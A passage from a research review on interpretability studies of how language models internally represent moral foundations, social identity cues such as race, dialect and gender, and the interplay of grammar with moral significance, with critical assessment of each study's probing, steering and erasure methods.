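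Loaded vocabulary could also explain the shared component, which may be little more than what "betrayed" has in common with other words for wrongdoing. The study uses the same 240 pairs as the moral-word probe, and word counts can separate the sentences in those pairs with 86 per cent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the pool the pairs came from, so the moral sentences may also share its habits of phrasing.

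Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on OLMo-2 7B with 30 of the original scenarios that psychologists had tested, five per foundation. The average cosine was again positive and much higher, at 0.42 to 0.62. But this time all six directions shared a neutral baseline, a design that produced a cosine of 0.53 for nonmoral concepts. The replication is therefore little evidence of a common moral component.

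The study came close to testing whether models represent moral weight separately from grammar. Grammaticality is one of its six non-moral concepts, but the 0.013 figure measures how those six relate to one another, not to the moral directions. The probes already exist, so computing the cosines between the moral and grammaticality directions would take almost no extra work.

### Moral dilemmas

If a model has one direction for care and another for authority, it might represent a conflict between care and authority as a mixture of the two directions. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of moral foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol by giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Probes learned to separate the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, and each probe gave a dilemma direction *d*.

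The study then measured how much of *d* lies in the plane that the two relevant foundation directions span:

share = |projection of *d* onto the plane|² / |*d*|²

At the best layer for each pair, the share averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by foundations unrelated to the dilemma and about 0.001 expected for a random direction. So the direction for a dilemma such as care against authority contains some of both foundations, usually in about equal amounts. Dilemmas that have a foundation in common also have more similar directions than dilemmas that don't.

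About 88 per cent of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the moral tension itself, but writing style and noise are more ordinary explanations. The dilemmas are short narratives, while the foundation pairs are plain statements, and the study finds that this difference explains why the two kinds of direction form separate clusters. Each probe was also trained on only 16 pairs, so its direction could be very noisy.

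A low share means little, since a dilemma direction could lie mostly outside the plane of its foundations simply because it came from different texts. In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson compared two directions for each foundation, one from the 240 pairs and one from the psychologists' scenarios. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, so the two directions for a foundation shared at most about 4 per cent of their squared length. The dilemma directions in that model averaged 9 per cent in the plane of their foundations. The two comparisons use different methods, however, and directions drawn from only five scenarios per foundation are noisy.

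### Do the foundations form two groups?

Neither study found the two clusters that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. In the geometry study, the 15 cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B average 0.265 for foundations in the same predicted group and 0.260 for foundations in different groups. If the model followed the theory, the same-group average should be clearly higher.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by comparing the predicted grouping with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions in total, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual *p*-values in this model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth. Those ranks still count against a strong effect.

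Yu and colleagues used different texts, models and measures from the geometry study, but found some of the same departures from the theory. The theory groups fairness with care, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models. In the geometry study, fairness also had a higher cosine with authority (0.29) than with care (0.26) at layer 7. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and had the highest cosine of any pair at layer 7 in the geometry study. These two foundations are hardly separate, which fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as irreducible dimensions.

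The studies disagree about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found it isolated from the other foundations in 12 of 14 models, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's clustering grouped it with care at 10 of 16 layers. Differences in the texts could easily explain the disagreement, since Reddit posts and model-written sentences about sanctity may describe quite different things.

Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group moral sentences by their hidden states in the 7B model, without the labels, and the groups barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. Probes can find the foundations, but the model's representations of moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

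The missing clusters don't necessarily set models apart from people. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the division into individualizing and binding foundations varied across cultures, and fairness did not always cluster with care.

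## Does the social identity in a sentence have its own representation?

If a model's hidden states change when "Emily" replaces "Fatima" in "The landlord asked Fatima for references", the model may have encoded only who the landlord asked. To show that it also associates an evaluation with the group the name suggests, an experiment would have to find that changing the name changes something like the model's estimate of the tenant's reliability.

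A probe that identifies the group in a sentence can't test whether a model treats groups differently, because the model could recognize every group and still treat them all alike. Sentences that insult a group can't easily test it either, because a model that encodes the hostility may only be representing what the sentence says.

### Race and ethnicity cues

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) studied the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic statements about minorities, and from hospital notes. Some of the notes state the patient's race, and others only imply it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter.

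The researchers averaged each text's hidden states over all tokens at the last layer and trained linear probes to identify the group:

| Texts | Groups to choose from | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 4 | 75 to 78 |
| Hospital notes that name a race | 3 | 90 to 94 |
| Hospital notes that hint at it | 3 | 76 to 82 |

The groups in the hospital data are very unequal in size, which can inflate accuracy. On a score that gives each group equal weight, the probes reached 0.70 to 0.85 on notes that named a race and 0.74 to 0.80 on notes that only implied one. Hu and colleagues don't report a words-only baseline for any of these results. A classifier based on word counts would probably also do well, at least on notes that name the race.

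To interpret the probes, the researchers converted each group's direction into scores for possible next tokens. Many directions gave high scores to related words, such as "tribes" and "indigenous" for Native Americans. However, the top 20 tokens for Qwen's "Black" direction were mostly code fragments and unrelated words. A probe can therefore classify texts fairly well using a direction that has no obvious connection to the group's name.

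Hu and colleagues then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe, and kept those that promoted words related to the probe's group. One neuron in Llama promotes Chinese surnames, and several neurons for Native Americans promote words like "colonial". A neuron in Qwen promotes "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". The researchers describe such associations as harmful, but "segregation" is also part of Black American history. The neuron shows that the model connects the group with racism, which isn't the same as representing the group negatively.

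The neurons were only partly selective. Those for Latino cues in Llama and Qwen responded clearly to texts about Latinos, but those for Asian and Native American cues often responded weakly to texts about the matching group.

Next, the researchers asked the models to infer patients' race from notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, while Qwen made 36 errors in total and Mistral made 21. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so Llama's errors may reflect how it classifies Russia rather than any attitude towards White or Asian people.

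Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons contributed to the errors by forcing the relevant ones to strongly negative values. With neurons found from notes that name a race, the mildest setting corrected all of Qwen's misclassified cases, about 80 per cent of Llama's and 75 per cent of Mistral's. Suppressing neurons found from indirect cues had less effect and left some of the original errors. At the strongest setting, Qwen gave no valid answer in 63 per cent of cases.

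The researchers conclude that the bias is spread too widely for a few neurons to control it. But the successful interventions may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the neurons promote words like "Asian" shortly before the model answers, so reversing them should make "Asian" a less likely answer for any patient. The experiment would be more informative if it also measured how often the altered models still recognized Asian patients.

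### Names on mortgage applications

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study by two Bank of England economists, comes closer to testing evaluation. It used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The finances were the same within each pair, but one applicant had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved the two groups at similar rates and with similar confidence.

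Its hidden states did differ, and the distance between the two groups' averages grew from zero to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer. This growth is hard to interpret on its own because hidden-state vectors often get longer in later layers, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo.

Steering gave stronger evidence. At some middle layers, adding a large multiple of the difference between the averages reversed nearly all the targeted decisions. Steering in the late layers often did little, but differences taken from those layers also worked when added at a middle layer, so they contain something the model can use.

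Tripathy and Buckmann also found that pushing White applicants' hidden states towards the Black average changed decisions much more than pushing Black applicants' hidden states towards the White average did. They interpret this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias.

A simpler explanation is that the vector happens to point partly towards "deny", since almost any vector points slightly towards one answer or the other. Adding it would then turn approvals into denials, and subtracting it would only strengthen approvals. The asymmetry ran the opposite way in Qwen2.5, which is hard to explain by a stereotype that both models learned from similar text.

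The researchers compared names within each race and conclude that differences between individual names don't explain the signal. Still, the evidence that the models encode the names' racial associations is much stronger than the evidence that they encode a lower opinion of one group. Sparse autoencoders also failed to trace the difference to particular features.

### Stereotypes in four languages

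In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes directly. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, with questions about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using it. Without more information, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell. Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When told that the grandson was struggling, Llama answered correctly in three languages but still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

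The researchers attached either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to texts with this kind of extra information, then used probes to classify which answer was attached. The probes did best in the middle layers, with average scores of 0.85 to 0.90 out of 1, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

However, the stereotyped answer was also the wrong answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting a contradiction with the text. It could also learn that "grandfather" tends to be the stereotyped answer in questions about phones. Shuffling the labels doesn't test either possibility. *FairSteer* (2025) reports that a linear classifier separated biased from unbiased activations with over 90 per cent accuracy from layer 14 of Mistral-7B onwards. That classifier may also have relied on wording or correctness.

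To estimate where the information influences the answer, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching. It estimates the effect of replacing a hidden state *h* with *h′* from another run as

change in answer score ≈ *g*·(*h′* − *h*)

where *g* measures how much the score would change if each number in *h* changed slightly. The estimated influence was greatest at the last layer in all three models, between 36 and 53 per cent of the model's depth after the probes' best layer.

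The gap shows that the layer where a probe works best may be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. It doesn't show that models first represent a stereotype and only later use it, because the method itself partly produces a late peak. The hidden state after the last layer determines the answer whatever the question is about.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features that responded differently to stereotyped and control answers. For Llama, 139 of the selected features had published descriptions, and 123 matched the right social category. They included features for pronouns, family roles, body weight and old age. This is good evidence that the features represent identity-related concepts, but they may not encode stereotypes, because a feature for old age would respond differently to "grandfather" and "grandson" even in a model without stereotypes.

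Removing the features one at a time had mixed effects on a separate test of stereotypes. In one set of Llama features, 62.5 per cent of the measured effects were reductions in bias. Removing the disability features in that set increased bias on average, but removing disability features from Gemma reduced it. In a second set of features for the same Llama model, the average effect across all categories was almost zero.

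No feature had a consistent effect across all social categories, and only 6 to 18 per cent had a consistent effect across languages. This is some evidence against a single feature for stereotyping in general, but not strong evidence, because the test for consistency compares the variation in a feature's effect with the effect's average size, and small, noisy effects will usually fail it.

### Grammatical gender and social gender

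Gender is a useful test because it can be a feature of grammar as well as a social identity. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, although neither has a social gender. "Actriz" (actress) is feminine and also refers to a woman. A model could represent both kinds of gender with one direction or with separate directions.

*Beyond Content* (2025) found that the grammatical gender of a word in a prompt influenced the gender of the people that image generators drew. This finding is about images, so it doesn't show how a language model represents grammatical and social gender internally.

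Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, trace attempts to separate grammatical gender from social gender to 2019 work by Zhou and colleagues on fixed word vectors. Xiao and Li extended the idea to models that represent words in context. They used four encoders, which represent text but don't generate it as a chatbot does.

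They put about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things into neutral sentence templates. The difference of means between the masculine and feminine nouns gave a direction for grammatical gender. The researchers removed this direction from nouns they had held out, and from 100 pairs of job titles per language, such as "actor" and "actriz". They then measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine words was left:

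| Language | Model | Noun gap removed (per cent) | Job-title gap kept (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | BETO | 98 | 92 |
| Spanish | mBERT | 98 | 78 |
| Spanish | XLM-R | 96 | 83 |
| French | CamemBERT | 99 | 78 |
| French | mBERT | 97 | 77 |
| French | XLM-R | 98 | 76 |

The noun results are nearly guaranteed because this kind of erasure makes the two averages equal. With thousands of nouns, the held-out ones will have almost the same averages. This also helps explain why the method beat two kinds of trained classifier.

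The job titles are more informative. If grammatical and social gender shared a single direction, removing it should also have closed the gap between "actor" and "actriz", but at least three-quarters of that gap remained.

The paper's formulas are inconsistent, so it is not entirely clear what this gap measures. One version measures it along the direction the researchers had just removed, which would leave nothing to measure. Another uses a separate direction for social gender, and only this reading fits the reported scores.

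The remaining gap might also be partly grammatical, since "actor" and "actriz" have different endings and a model may represent the grammar of words for people differently from the grammar of words for things. A clearer test would use words like the Spanish "víctima" (victim), which is grammatically feminine even when the victim is a man. If a model represents the two kinds of gender separately, then for a male victim, a probe for social gender should output "male" and a probe for grammatical gender should output "feminine".

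### Keeping the king male

A related question is whether a model separates factual gender from gender stereotypes. The word "king" refers to a man. A salesperson can be of any gender, but a model may still associate the word with "he". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove stereotypes from three Llama models while keeping factual gender.

They gave the models prompts like "The salesperson laughed because" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then fitted

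P("he") − P("she") = *a* × stereotype score + *b* × factual score + constant

where the two scores come from people's ratings of each word. A model with no stereotypes would have *a* = 0, and a model that respects the meaning of "king" would have a large *b*.

In theory, erasing one kind of information leaves the other intact if they lie in perpendicular parts of the space and meet a further condition of independence. Limisiewicz and colleagues doubt that real models meet these conditions. They therefore compared plain erasure with a version that spares dimensions linked to factual gender. Both versions edited the weights of MLP layers in the upper half of the model. Their coefficients imply that this much of each effect survived:

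| Model | Erasure | Stereotype effect left (per cent) | Factual effect left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Plain | 50 | 55 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sparing factual gender | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 2 13B | Plain | 40 | 49 |
| Llama 2 13B | Sparing factual gender | 49 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 32 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sparing factual gender | 53 | 63 |

Erasure always weakened the effect of factual gender less than the effect of stereotypes, so the two aren't identical. But both effects fell substantially in every model. Sparing factual gender also left more of the stereotypes in place, as one would expect from simply erasing less.

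The overlap may come from how the researchers chose what to erase. They looked for changes that make "he" or "she" more likely, and a model uses those pronouns whether the gender is a fact, as with "king", or a stereotype, as with "salesperson". The model could represent the fact and the stereotype separately in earlier layers and still lose both when an edit damages how it produces pronouns.

### Dialect as a sign of identity

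A dialect's grammar can suggest who is speaking. "Ain't nobody" follows the rules of African American English, and many readers will guess the speaker's race from it, although the words don't mention race.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) compared how models describe speakers of African American English and Standard American English, using an existing collection of 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in each dialect. They measured the probability that models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of each speaker. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most models associated African American English with more negative traits than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave more favorable descriptions when the text named the race. Training on human feedback widened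 the gap between the descriptions based on dialect and those based on named race.

This is one of the clearest signs that a model can evaluate the same group differently depending on whether a text names the group or uses a dialect associated with it. A probe trained on the word "Black" might therefore miss what the model associates with the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji repeated the test with ten open models and 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. For an adjective such as "reliable" or "shady", they computed

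*q* = log-probability after the dialect version − log-probability after the standard version

Negative adjectives were about 17 per cent more likely after African American English than after the standard version (average *q* = 0.154), and about 13 per cent more likely after Nigerian Pidgin (0.123). They were less likely after Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety (−0.167). The models therefore responded differently to the two Nigerian varieties.

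The effects are small, and only modestly larger than those from a control comparing people who like red with people who like blue. Some opposites also became more likely together. After Nigerian Pidgin, the models assigned higher probabilities to both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate, which isn't a coherent stereotype.

Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the standard version, while Nigerian Standard English was easier. Across the four varieties, text that was harder to predict tended to have more negative associations, with a correlation of 0.92. Four data points can't establish a general relationship, but they make it hard to tell whether the negative associations reflect bias against the speakers or difficulty with the text.

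Other tests of models' outputs have had similar results. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, often give standard English higher scores too.

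*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect tend to underuse its grammatical features but still include stereotyped content. This suggests a model can produce the stereotypes without much of the grammar that signals the identity.

There is much less evidence from inside models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) computed a dialect direction in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The direction is the average difference between a model's hidden states for 7,000 tweets in African American English and its hidden states for Gemini's translations of them into standard English.

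When a text was in African American English, adding this direction made the models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to continue it in that dialect, but it changed their choice of dialect by less than 3 points after standard English.

The researchers also compared four classes of grammatical features. The preference for standard English was strongest when a tweet contained clause-level constructions like "ain't nobody" and weaker when it contained verb forms like "we was". The dialect direction comes from whole tweets, so it can include spelling and slang as well as grammar.

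It also doesn't show how the models evaluate the speakers. The study's closest test had the models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The tweets were translated into standard English and back. Among those that kept their original label after the round trip, 13 to 48 per cent, depending on the model, got a different label in standard English. Steering made the labels agree more often.

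That could mean the dialect direction influences how positive a text seems. But if the same vector was added to both versions, the difference between them would not have changed at that layer. The labels might agree more often only because the steered model is less sensitive to small differences of any kind. A direct test would be to remove the dialect direction and check whether adjectives like "shady" become less likely while the model still understands the tweet.

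### Slurs and reclaimed words

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) explains that a slur both classifies someone as a member of a group and expresses an attitude towards that group. The attitude can vary while the group stays the same. Someone who quotes a slur to object to it doesn't normally share the attitude, and members of the group may reclaim the word and use it with pride or affection.

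Readers don't always agree on how a slur is being used. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), members of the affected communities agreed fairly well on whom a slur targeted but much less on how to interpret it or whether it was harmful. A researcher could therefore label the targeted group with some confidence, but would have no single set of correct labels for training a probe to detect the attitude.

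A writer's membership in the group doesn't determine how the word is meant either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests models as content moderators, and one of its prompts instructs them to assume that the writer belongs to the community that has reclaimed the word. The models must still decide whether the use is reclaimed or derogatory, because people can disparage members of their own group.

These studies all examine people's judgments or models' answers. No published experiment appears to test whether a model's hidden states distinguish a reclaimed slur from a hostile one, or a quoted slur from one the speaker means. So there is no evidence yet from hidden states on whether models separate the two parts of a slur's meaning.

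Researchers could fairly easily design such an experiment by keeping the sentence containing the slur fixed and changing only an earlier sentence that introduces the speaker. The introduction has to come first to affect the hidden state at the slur. Researchers would also put the same two introductions before a sentence without a slur, to measure how much the speaker's identity alone changes the hidden states. If the output of a probe for hostility changes with the speaker's identity only when the slur follows, and the output of a probe for the targeted group stays the same throughout, the model would be representing the group separately from the attitude.

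## Where do grammar and significance affect each other?

"The guard hit the prisoner" and "The prisoner hit the guard" contain the same words, but most readers would judge the two acts differently, because a guard has power over a prisoner. A model that ignored grammar would have to give both sentences the same moral significance. In any model that gets such sentences right, moral significance therefore cannot be fully independent of grammar.

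Word order alone isn't enough either:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Guard named first | The guard hit the prisoner. | The guard was hit by the prisoner. |
| Prisoner named first | The prisoner hit the guard. | The prisoner was hit by the guard. |

To tell who did the hitting, you need to know both which man comes first and whether the sentence is passive. A model has to use these two facts jointly. It can't just add a score for word order to a score for voice, because the scores for the two sentences in which the guard attacks would add up to the same total as the scores for the two in which he is the victim.

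A model that uses grammar to compute significance can still store the result separately. Once it has identified the guard as the attacker, later layers could represent the abuse along the same direction for active and passive sentences. Erasing information about voice at different layers could test this. The moral distinction should disappear after erasure in an early layer, where the model still needs voice to identify the attacker, but remain after erasure in a late layer.

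### Who did what to whom

Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe did well on sentences about roles, but those pairs replace a word and never reverse who acts on whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, did test reversals, though without any moral content. They started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each one's hidden state with those of rewritten versions:

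- reversed roles: "The author saved the lawyer"
- passive: "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- synonyms: "The attorney rescued the writer"

In all four models tested, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was, although only the passive describes the same event. The 117 people who rated the sentences' similarity judged the passive to be closer to the original.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the hidden states more than roles do. But their comparison also varies the wording, since the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Wording clearly mattered, because the version with synonyms was less similar to the original than either of these, even though it keeps both the roles and the structure.

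In a second experiment, the researchers looked for roles anywhere in the hidden state. They wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They subtracted one sentence's hidden state from another's and trained a linear classifier to detect whether both sentences had the same giver. They used ten structures for training and the other two for testing. If the sentences had all been simple actives and passives, the classifier might have succeeded through a shortcut, combining noun order with the word "by".

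Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63 per cent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which structures the researchers held out.

This test could miss roles that a simpler probe would find. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if the giver is the same, and 2 or −2 if not, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier would fail unless the pairs came in a consistent order, even though the hidden states encode the giver perfectly.

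The same kind of classifier was much more accurate when it used attention weights. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights for how much one word's vector draws on another's. With the weights of one head in BERT, the classifier was 79 per cent accurate, and its accuracy was about the same however much the two structures differed. In that head, the verb drew more on the giver than on the recipient in most structures. Denning and colleagues could run this analysis only on BERT, because in the other models a word can't draw on later words.

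BERT computes something close to "who did it" across many sentence structures, but the hidden state that stands for the whole sentence seems to contain little of this information. It may be at other tokens, such as the verb. If so, a moral probe that reads only the end of a sentence could also miss it. The four models date from 2018 to 2023 and were trained only to predict words, so current models may represent roles more strongly.

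### Negation

Negation also changes significance through grammar. "She never betrayed her sister" contains the word "betrayed" but describes no betrayal. The most detailed recent evidence on how models process negation comes from factual prompts. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked which of two answers was more probable, the right one or the one that would be right without "not". Guessing would give 50 per cent:

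| Model | Without "not" | With "not" | With "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

Adding "not" nearly always moved the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers stopped attention in the later layers from moving information between words. Accuracy rose in every model, so late attention had been promoting the answer that would fit the sentence without "not". The rise is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried every layer as the starting point and reported the best result.

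Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produce the correct answer. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Middle layers then send a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, so that "not gas" promotes words like "solid". The same layers also suppress "gas", but less strongly. This counts against the idea that models only sum word associations, since "not" has no association with solids on its own.

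None of these prompts is emotional or moral. Tigges and colleagues found that negation affects the sentiment direction, but that doesn't show whether models process "not cruel" in the same steps as "not gas". If they do, a probe in the middle layers might detect kindness while later layers promote words associated with cruelty. Two researchers who probed different layers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence.

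The form of the negation may also matter. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even modern models struggle to generalize negation across sentence structures. A probe that works for "did not betray" may therefore fail for "nobody betrayed".

### When moral content changes grammar ratings

Significance can also affect grammar. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with grammatical correctness. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of errors. The worst version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes".

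About 41 people rated each of the 68 sentences for morality and about as many rated it for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), so people kept the two kinds of goodness apart. The researchers then asked more than 30 models for the same ratings. The table shows how a model's grammar ratings correlated with people's ratings:

| Model | With people's grammar ratings | With people's moral ratings |
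|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects, even though the printed version contains an error ("my retirement saving").

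The influence ran only one way, from morality to grammar. Every model's moral ratings closely tracked people's and were about as unrelated to grammar as people's were.

Cho and colleagues' table doesn't fit well with their claim that the confusion occurs largely in open models and not in closed ones. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had the strongest confusion of any model they asked for ratings, and Qwen3 32B, an open model, had none. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show it. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 72B showed nearly as much confusion as the 7B version.

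Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40 after the researchers rewrote the sentences so that versions with more errors were no less predictable for the model than those with fewer. They did this to test whether immoral and ungrammatical sentences both get low ratings simply because both are unusual.

The confusion extends to prices. A second set of sentences mentions an irrelevant object in the background, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the object's value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings of the sentences, but only at 0.30 with the object's actual price. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of the word "good" in training text lead models to represent different kinds of goodness in overlapping ways.

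### Is the confusion in the representations?

Ratings are outputs, so they don't show whether the hidden states mix morality with grammar or the model mixes them only when it answers. Cho and colleagues therefore computed two difference-of-means vectors at the last token of a sentence. One came from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and the other from sentences like "They were playing soccer last night" and ungrammatical versions of them. They then projected each of the 68 test sentences onto both vectors.

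At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, where the overlap was greatest, scores along the moral and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75. The grammar scores depended on both morality and grammatical errors, while the moral scores depended on morality but not detectably on errors. The reported statistics imply that morality accounted for about three times as much of the variation in grammar scores as errors did.

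That last result may be due more to the vector than to the model. If a vector sorts sentences mainly by morality, it is a poor measure of grammar on those sentences. The problem is worse in Gemma-2 9B, where the number of errors had no significant effect on scores along the grammar vector at any layer from 3 to 30. The model may represent grammar in a direction that this vector does not capture, perhaps because agreement errors in short, simple sentences differ from the errors in the test set. The test sentences also differ so much in morality that even a slight tilt of the grammar vector towards morality would greatly affect the scores.

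The price results add to this doubt. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the moral and price vectors correlated positively in an early layer (0.37) but strongly negatively in a middle one (−0.80). If both vectors reflected a single shared signal for goodness, this correlation should not change sign between layers.

The researchers also intervened. With *d* as the moral vector scaled to length 1, they replaced each hidden state *x* with

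*x* − 2(*d·x*)*d*

Cho and colleagues subtracted the moral component twice, which reverses it instead of removing it as the usual erasure formula does. They did this because ordinary erasure hadn't worked reliably in their checks.

Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B made its grammar ratings agree better with people's, though the effect varied between layers. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of irrelevant properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B.

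Reversing the moral component helps, which is strange. Suppose the model's grammar rating is *g* + *km*, where *g* is the quality of the grammar, *m* is the morality of the act and *k* is how strongly morality affects the rating. If the component carried all of the moral influence, reversing it would give *g* − *km*, which is just as far from *g*, and the model would overrate the grammar of sentences about immoral acts. But reversing the component means subtracting it twice, so if it carried only half of the influence, that would remove all of it and leave *g*.

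One other result fits this explanation. Reversing the moral component only lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the vector had carried all the moral information, the correlation should have become negative. Most of that information was still there, so Cho and colleagues' claim that they repaired the confusion by removing it is too strong.

The intervention is still good evidence that the moral vector has some influence on grammar ratings, and that Qwen2.5 7B had more accurate information about grammar than its ordinary ratings showed. Morality can therefore distort a model's answers about grammar even when the model represents grammar well enough.

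### What steering does to fluency

If an emotion or moral direction overlaps with grammar, steering with it (adding it to the hidden states) should damage the grammar of the output. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model rated how comprehensible texts were after steering towards different emotions. The texts kept their form and clarity up to a strength of about 0.15 on the study's scale, then got progressively worse. This limit differed between emotions.

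In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the fluency of 22,400 steered texts from each model. Fluency held until steering strength reached about 40% of the range tested, then collapsed. The texts expressed the intended concept most often at about that strength, so steering could achieve nearly its full effect without losing fluency.

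This is mild evidence of separation, because a vector that always changed grammar along with the concept would leave no such range. But the fluency score doesn't measure grammar alone. Texts got the middle score for "noticeable issues with grammar, coherence, or naturalness", so a grammatical text that made no sense could score the same as a sensible one full of grammatical errors.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, is also a poor test of grammar. When Jeong raised the strength of emotion steering tenfold, Llama 3.2 produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 1,870, and Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese. But the Gemma 3 models produced repetitions like "contentment contentment", which are useless as text but have a low perplexity because they are easy to predict.

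A better test would measure grammar alone and include the usual control, random vectors of the same length. For example, a researcher could steer towards sadness and measure how strongly the model still prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the sadness vector weakened this preference more than the random vectors did, it would be interfering with grammar in particular.

Erasure should do less harm than steering, since it removes only what the hidden state already has along a direction. Acevedo and colleagues removed the direction for a sentence's whole meaning without making the sentence's template harder to identify, which suggests that removing only the moral or emotional part of the meaning would be safe too. But that depends on finding the direction from texts balanced for grammar.

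### An experiment that would test separation directly

A direct test could be built from the sentences about the guard and the prisoner. Researchers would need many such pairs, with people's ratings of how wrong each act is. Each pair would appear in many structures, like the 12 that Denning and colleagues used, and in several wordings, such as "The warder struck the inmate".

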